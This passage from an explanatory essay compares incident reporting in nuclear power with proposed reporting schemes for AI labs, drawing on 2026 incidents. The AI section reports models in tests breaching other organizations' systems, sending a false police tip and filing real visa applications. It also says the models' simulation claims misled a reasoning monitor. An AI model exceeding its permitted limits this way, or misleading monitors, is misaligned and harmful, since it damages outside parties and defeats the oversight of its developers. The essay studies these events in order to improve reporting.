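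When a plant's staff start reporting more, the regulator sees more failures and may be tempted to take action against the plant. INSAG warns that overreaction could stifle changes that would make the plant safer in the long run. But the regulator can't easily tell whether reports are rising because staff have become more candid or because the plant has become more dangerous.

INSAG checks whether people are reporting enough by comparing the number of near misses they report with the number of events that had real consequences. It says research shows that near misses usually outnumber such events by at least ten to one, but it cites none of this research. If a plant records 10 events with consequences and 30 near misses in a year, its staff are probably leaving many near misses unreported. A high ratio is less informative, since workers can raise it by filing trivial reports. The ratio also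 depends on how people define a near miss, as with the close encounters near Washington. INSAG says that indicators of safety culture are hard to measure reliably and should not be given too much weight.

### How a plant handles a report

The IAEA's Safety Guide SSG-50, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018), contains more practical detail. Its recommendations for a plant's operator come down to six steps:

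1. Staff and contractors report events, near misses, faulty procedures and other concerns. The system may record their names, but they can also report anonymously. Managers acknowledge each report and give the reporter feedback.
2. A team with technical and human-factors expertise screens the reports by what happened and what could have happened. It also screens reports from other plants, and should not dismiss one merely because the equipment differs. If it decides that an important event elsewhere does not apply, it records why.
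3. Investigators look for causes, in more depth for more serious events. They establish facts and do not assign blame. If something similar has happened at the plant before, they find out why the earlier remedy failed.
4. Managers correct the causes. The manager responsible for each action helps to design it and answers for carrying it out. Only senior managers can postpone or cancel a major action, and the plant periodically assesses whether the risk from all the unfinished ones together is still acceptable.
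5. The operator shares the lessons with other plants, designers, regulators and international systems. Its own staff use them in training and in briefings before a job.
6. The operator checks whether the programme works, through self-assessments, comparisons with other organizations and independent peer reviews.

Staff also code the reports so they can spot trends in minor events. SSG-50 recommends that regulators require reports on at least twelve kinds of event, including forced shutdowns, excessive radiation exposure and safety system failures.

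The programme gives the operator the information and the authority to act on it, whereas ASRS can only alert others. In 1978, a rule like the one in step 4 would have assigned to a named manager the question that two departments at Babcock & Wilcox left open. SSG-50's definition of a just culture is also closer to Reason's than INSAG's checklist is. That definition protects people whose actions were "commensurate with their experience and training", but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

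### Sharing between countries

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience, or IRS, does for countries roughly what the American institute does for plants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) created it in 1979–1980 in response to weaknesses exposed by Three Mile Island, and now runs it jointly with the IAEA. Participation is voluntary. Each country appoints a coordinator, who reports events that matter for safety, along with their causes, corrective actions and lessons. Registered users receive an email about each new report. Unlike ASRS reports, IRS reports are not available to the public. The World Association of Nuclear Operators runs a similar system for plant operators.

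The IRS had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. They file few reports. The NEA counts 258 for 2012–2014, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* gives 246 for 2015–2017. With roughly 440 reactors operating worldwide, that is about one report a year for every five reactors. In the system's early years, the expected minimum was one per reactor per year. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, because the organizers later asked for more thorough reports and plants may have had fewer serious events. But coordinators largely decide for themselves what to send, so these figures don't measure how much goes unreported.

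Filing a report also does not ensure that anyone uses it. INSAG thought that the world's plants and regulators made too little use of operating experience, and in 2008 it published another report, INSAG-23, on improving the international system for sharing it. Coordinators do meet to discuss recent events and whether the same could happen in their own countries. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting that autumn with 35 participants from 23 countries and more than 20 presentations.

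### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a large cavity in its steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressure at that spot.

The industry had known about both parts of the problem. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988. French engineers had found cracks in similar nozzles in 1991, and inspectors had found more dangerous cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2001. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that Davis-Besse, the industry and the NRC had failed to follow up adequately on relevant operating experience. In 1977, the failure had been in passing on a lesson from Davis-Besse to other plants.

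INSAG-15 has a table of how safety typically declines, based on one that INSAG had published in 1999. The pattern therefore predates the discovery at Davis-Besse, and it matches much of what investigators later found there:

| Stage | Signs according to INSAG | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Good past results and praise from outside | The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer |
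| Complacency | Minor events begin, and managers delay improvements | Managers repeatedly put off cutting openings for inspecting and cleaning the lid |
| Denial | Events multiply, but staff treat them as isolated and do not pursue root causes | Boric acid clogged air coolers and rust clogged filters, and staff kept cleaning them and blamed other leaks |
| Danger | Potentially severe events occur, and managers reject criticism | The company argued against shutting down for an inspection by the end of 2001, and the NRC let it run until February |
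| Collapse | Everyone can see the problems, and the managers usually have to go | The plant stayed shut for two years, and the company replaced senior managers |

The fit is loosest in the fourth row, because the plant had no obviously severe event before the hole was discovered. INSAG says that organizations should recognize decline no later than early in the third stage, when few signs are visible. The clogged filters are easy to interpret once the hole is known. INSAG also doesn't say how many plants show the early signs and recover, so a match with the table can be a reason to inspect a plant, but it can't be used to predict a collapse.

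Engineers at Davis-Besse had recorded boric acid on the lid since the 1990s and had asked for better access to it. In Reason's terms, the plant had at least a partial reporting culture, but its learning culture failed. The regulator had trouble learning too. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) had a draft safety guide on how regulators can learn from their own experience.

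## AI labs: the incidents of 2026 and the proposals for reporting them

In July 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had gained access to other organizations' computer systems. Both companies had meant to isolate the tests from the outside world. Few rules specified what they had to report, so the disclosures mostly reflect what the companies chose to look for and disclose.

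### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the first intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

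OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and then reported it quickly, informing Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, and the head of Hugging Face said he believed there was "no malicious intent". *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who asked for "far more details" so that people could learn from the case. Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own update at that point consisted of seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

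OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organizations on 27 July, and the first two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

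In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. Transcripts are the records of what a model did and wrote during a test, and Anthropic was collecting them for an independent investigation by the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The tip took longer to surface than the Hugging Face breach, and the police criticized the delay. Anthropic also disclosed that a model meant to practise on a copy of a government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website.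 Officials processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

| Event | Date | Who noticed | Delay before the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | About a week |
| Three Anthropic incidents | April onwards | Anthropic by 24 July | Up to about three months |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic in August | About seven months |
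| False police tip | July | Anthropic in late September | About two months |

In all four rows, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Once it knew, it usually told those affected within days. This suggests that detection was a bigger problem than candour, but the sample is biased, since the table would not include an incident that a company noticed and kept quiet about. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

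Anthropic already had the evidence in its stored transcripts, much as British Airways kept flight-recorder data, but it had not searched them for this problem. It acknowledges that it and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It has since added monitors and tried them on the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

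It is still unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw anomalous activity before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked about this and about who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the matter. Anthropic had said in July that neither company knew of the misconfiguration, but an engineer could still have seen odd traffic and said nothing, or mentioned it and got no answer.

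### A first account that did not hold up

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' disposition to behave as intended. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and said that Claude had believed this.

Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers reran the models from points midway through the incidents and changed the evidence to see how the models would respond. They concluded that the models had been biased towards thinking the internet was simulated, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs, which it attributed to its wish to disclose quickly.

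Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its own models look worse. But the first account was more favourable to the company, which used it to argue that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's. A reporting scheme with a short deadline will collect many first accounts like this one, so it also needs a way to get corrected accounts later.

### An engineer, a model and the substitution test

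Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Suppose a single engineer had set up the test and left it connected, without intending harm or knowingly breaking a rule. An investigator applying Reason's substitution test would then ask what a comparable engineer would have done.

A comparable colleague would probably have made the same assumption, because the same fault affected tests over several months and nobody at either company caught it. Blaming the engineer would therefore only hide the lack of a check. As at Clapham, though, the result depends on which colleague is substituted. An AI researcher might take a partner's word that a test is sealed, while a network security specialist would probably try the connection before running a model instructed to hack. The result also depends on the date, since an engineer who made this mistake in December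 2026 would have had months of public warnings.

In the same post, Anthropic writes that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In a blameless postmortem, a practice from software engineering, a team reconstructs a failure without looking for someone to punish. Here the main effect is that Anthropic avoids blaming its partner, Irregular. That is a reasonable way to get a partner's cooperation, but Reason would want a line between an honest mistake and, say, an engineer skipping a required check. Anthropic doesn't draw one in the post.

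The engineer's verdict does not cover what the model did next. One can literally put a substitute in a model's place, and Anthropic more or less did. In a simulated replica of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Another model had stopped its attack during the real incident when it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

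Such figures are useful for engineering, but they can't show whether punishment is fair, which was the purpose of Reason's test. If most technicians would have made the same error, the fault probably lies in their working conditions, and punishing one of them is unfair. If most models would have taken the same harmful action, the fault may lie in how the company trained them all, but nobody is deciding whether to discipline a model. The decisions left to judge are made by people, such as how to train the model, whether to run it without the usual safeguards and who should watch it. Each would have to be compared with what someone else in the same position would have done. For a decision made by a whole company, the comparison would have to be with another company, and when only a few firms do this work, the fact that they all did the same thing is a weak excuse.

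### What the rules require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. With that threshold, the law will miss most of what Reason called free lessons.

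From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI objects that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

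There is no comparable federal duty in the United States. In October 2026, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and defines two kinds of event:

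- A control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected.
- A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

These definitions set a much lower threshold than California's. If a model gets around its restrictions and harms nobody, they count the event as an incident, while aviation would call it a near miss. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could use the word "uninstructed" to argue that its model was following instructions, although the definition also covers breaches of limits that the operator only implied. Anthropic's models, for example, had instructions to attack a target, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits. One model recognized that a company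 was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise.

Mandatory standards may follow. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and by mid-November it was discussing national standards for reporting them. On 3 December the task force and AI companies agreed deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

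### How to design a reporting scheme

The idea of copying aviation's approach to incident reporting is older than these incidents. In 2023 Kris Shrishak, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses. He argued that existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports, which come too late to prevent anything. In November 2025 Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and used the comparison to list the choices that designers of an AI scheme have to make. These include who reports to whom, which events count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made.

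ASRS collects reports from individual pilots and controllers, whereas most of the AI proposals would collect them from companies. A company can report only what its staff have noticed and passed on, so a national scheme depends on each lab having a reporting culture. The federal guidance also advises labs to open a reporting channel for affected outsiders. That would help with a victim like Hugging Face, but not with the two organizations that had noticed nothing.

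Who receives a report matters because people tend not to confess to those who can punish them. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, whose members would share what they learn, mainly about security incidents. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own flying error to ASRS, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the proposal has no public body to play the role NASA plays in ASRS. He fears that members would define incidents to suit themselves and that the lessons would stay inside the network. He wants reports to be confidential and lessons to be public, with narrow exceptions that the company involved does not decide alone. He doesn't want governments to have a veto, and he thinks industry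 is right to start quickly.

It isn't obvious which American body could play NASA's part. NIST's AI centre, which helped write the October guidance, has the technical knowledge. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House task force is also a poor candidate. It is designing a way for labs to report incidents, but it has also told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FAA handed its reports to NASA to avoid that kind of double role.

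GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, is the most detailed of these proposals on what should count and what should follow. Most of its seven recommendations correspond to something that went wrong, or nearly did, in 2026:

| GovAI's recommendation | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | The visa applications did no known harm |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's July incidents all occurred in tests |
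| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR is investigating Anthropic by agreement with the company |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic found a seven-month-old incident in stored transcripts |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | Relief proposed in Washington is for companies that suffer attacks |
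| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published its full report five weeks after its first disclosure |

The last recommendation is the closest to nuclear practice, where a named manager is responsible for each correction. The federal guidance also recommends that labs analyse the root cause and verify containment before restarting an agent. Because the guidance is voluntary, nobody checks whether they do.

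### Would a safe harbour protect the public or the companies?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made promptly and in good faith will not be used to punish the reporter. Hoefer explains that labs might want one because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Another lab needs these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor also needs them to build a case. Without protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to make the report short and vague. INSAG-15 warned nuclear regulators that overreacting to a rise in reports can have a similar effect.

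A reader named Justin Philip Flores disagreed in a comment under Accascina's article. Pilots file with ASRS partly because it gives them limited immunity, and he doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after a summer of containment failures. He also argued that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence cannot detect problems itself and so has little leverage. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not yet exist.

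Flores overstates how little outsiders can see. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder in its systems, independent researchers uncovered some other incidents, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its testing of an Anthropic model. But his main point holds, because outsiders mostly see events that reach their own systems, and the most instructive near misses may leave traces only in a lab's logs.

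Much of this dispute is about what a safe harbour would cover. A law could prevent anyone from using the report as evidence, or it could excuse the company for what its model did. The first is much easier to defend. Under American aviation law, parties to a damages suit can't use the NTSB's conclusions about an accident, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI law could similarly protect a lab's analysis of its own mistakes without also protecting the transcripts or limiting victims' claims.

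The starting point for the deadline would also need to be chosen carefully. If the clock started when a company detected an incident, Anthropic's report of the police tip might qualify as prompt, although the tip was about two months old. A lab could also avoid ever being late by never searching its logs. The FAA's rule for pilots avoids this by starting the ten days when the person knew or should have known of the violation. The same wording would give AI labs a reason to search for incidents, provided somebody defined how much searching is enough.

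American officials have so far proposed protection for a different group, companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The proposal might benefit Hugging Face but would not obviously help OpenAI.

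### When staff go over the company's head

Routine reporting and whistleblowing need different kinds of protection. An engineer who tells a manager "I left the test connected" expects the company to fix the problem and needs protection from discipline for the mistake. A whistleblower believes the company is hiding or ignoring a danger, reports it to someone with the power to act, and needs protection from retaliation for speaking. A lab that handles routine reports well should have fewer whistleblowers, but it still needs them because routine reporting fails when the managers who receive the reports are the ones hiding or ignoring the danger.

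SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. The updates meet Reason's demand for feedback better than many voluntary schemes.

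Other staff have less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. Current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they don't cover concerns about lawful conduct either.

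The engineer with the open connection would probably fall into it. If the incident is below California's threshold, failing to report it does not violate SB 53, and the danger may be too small to count as catastrophic. None of these laws stops the company from disciplining the engineer for the original mistake. Anthropic's agreement with METR also lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with the investigators, but the initial term is eight weeks.
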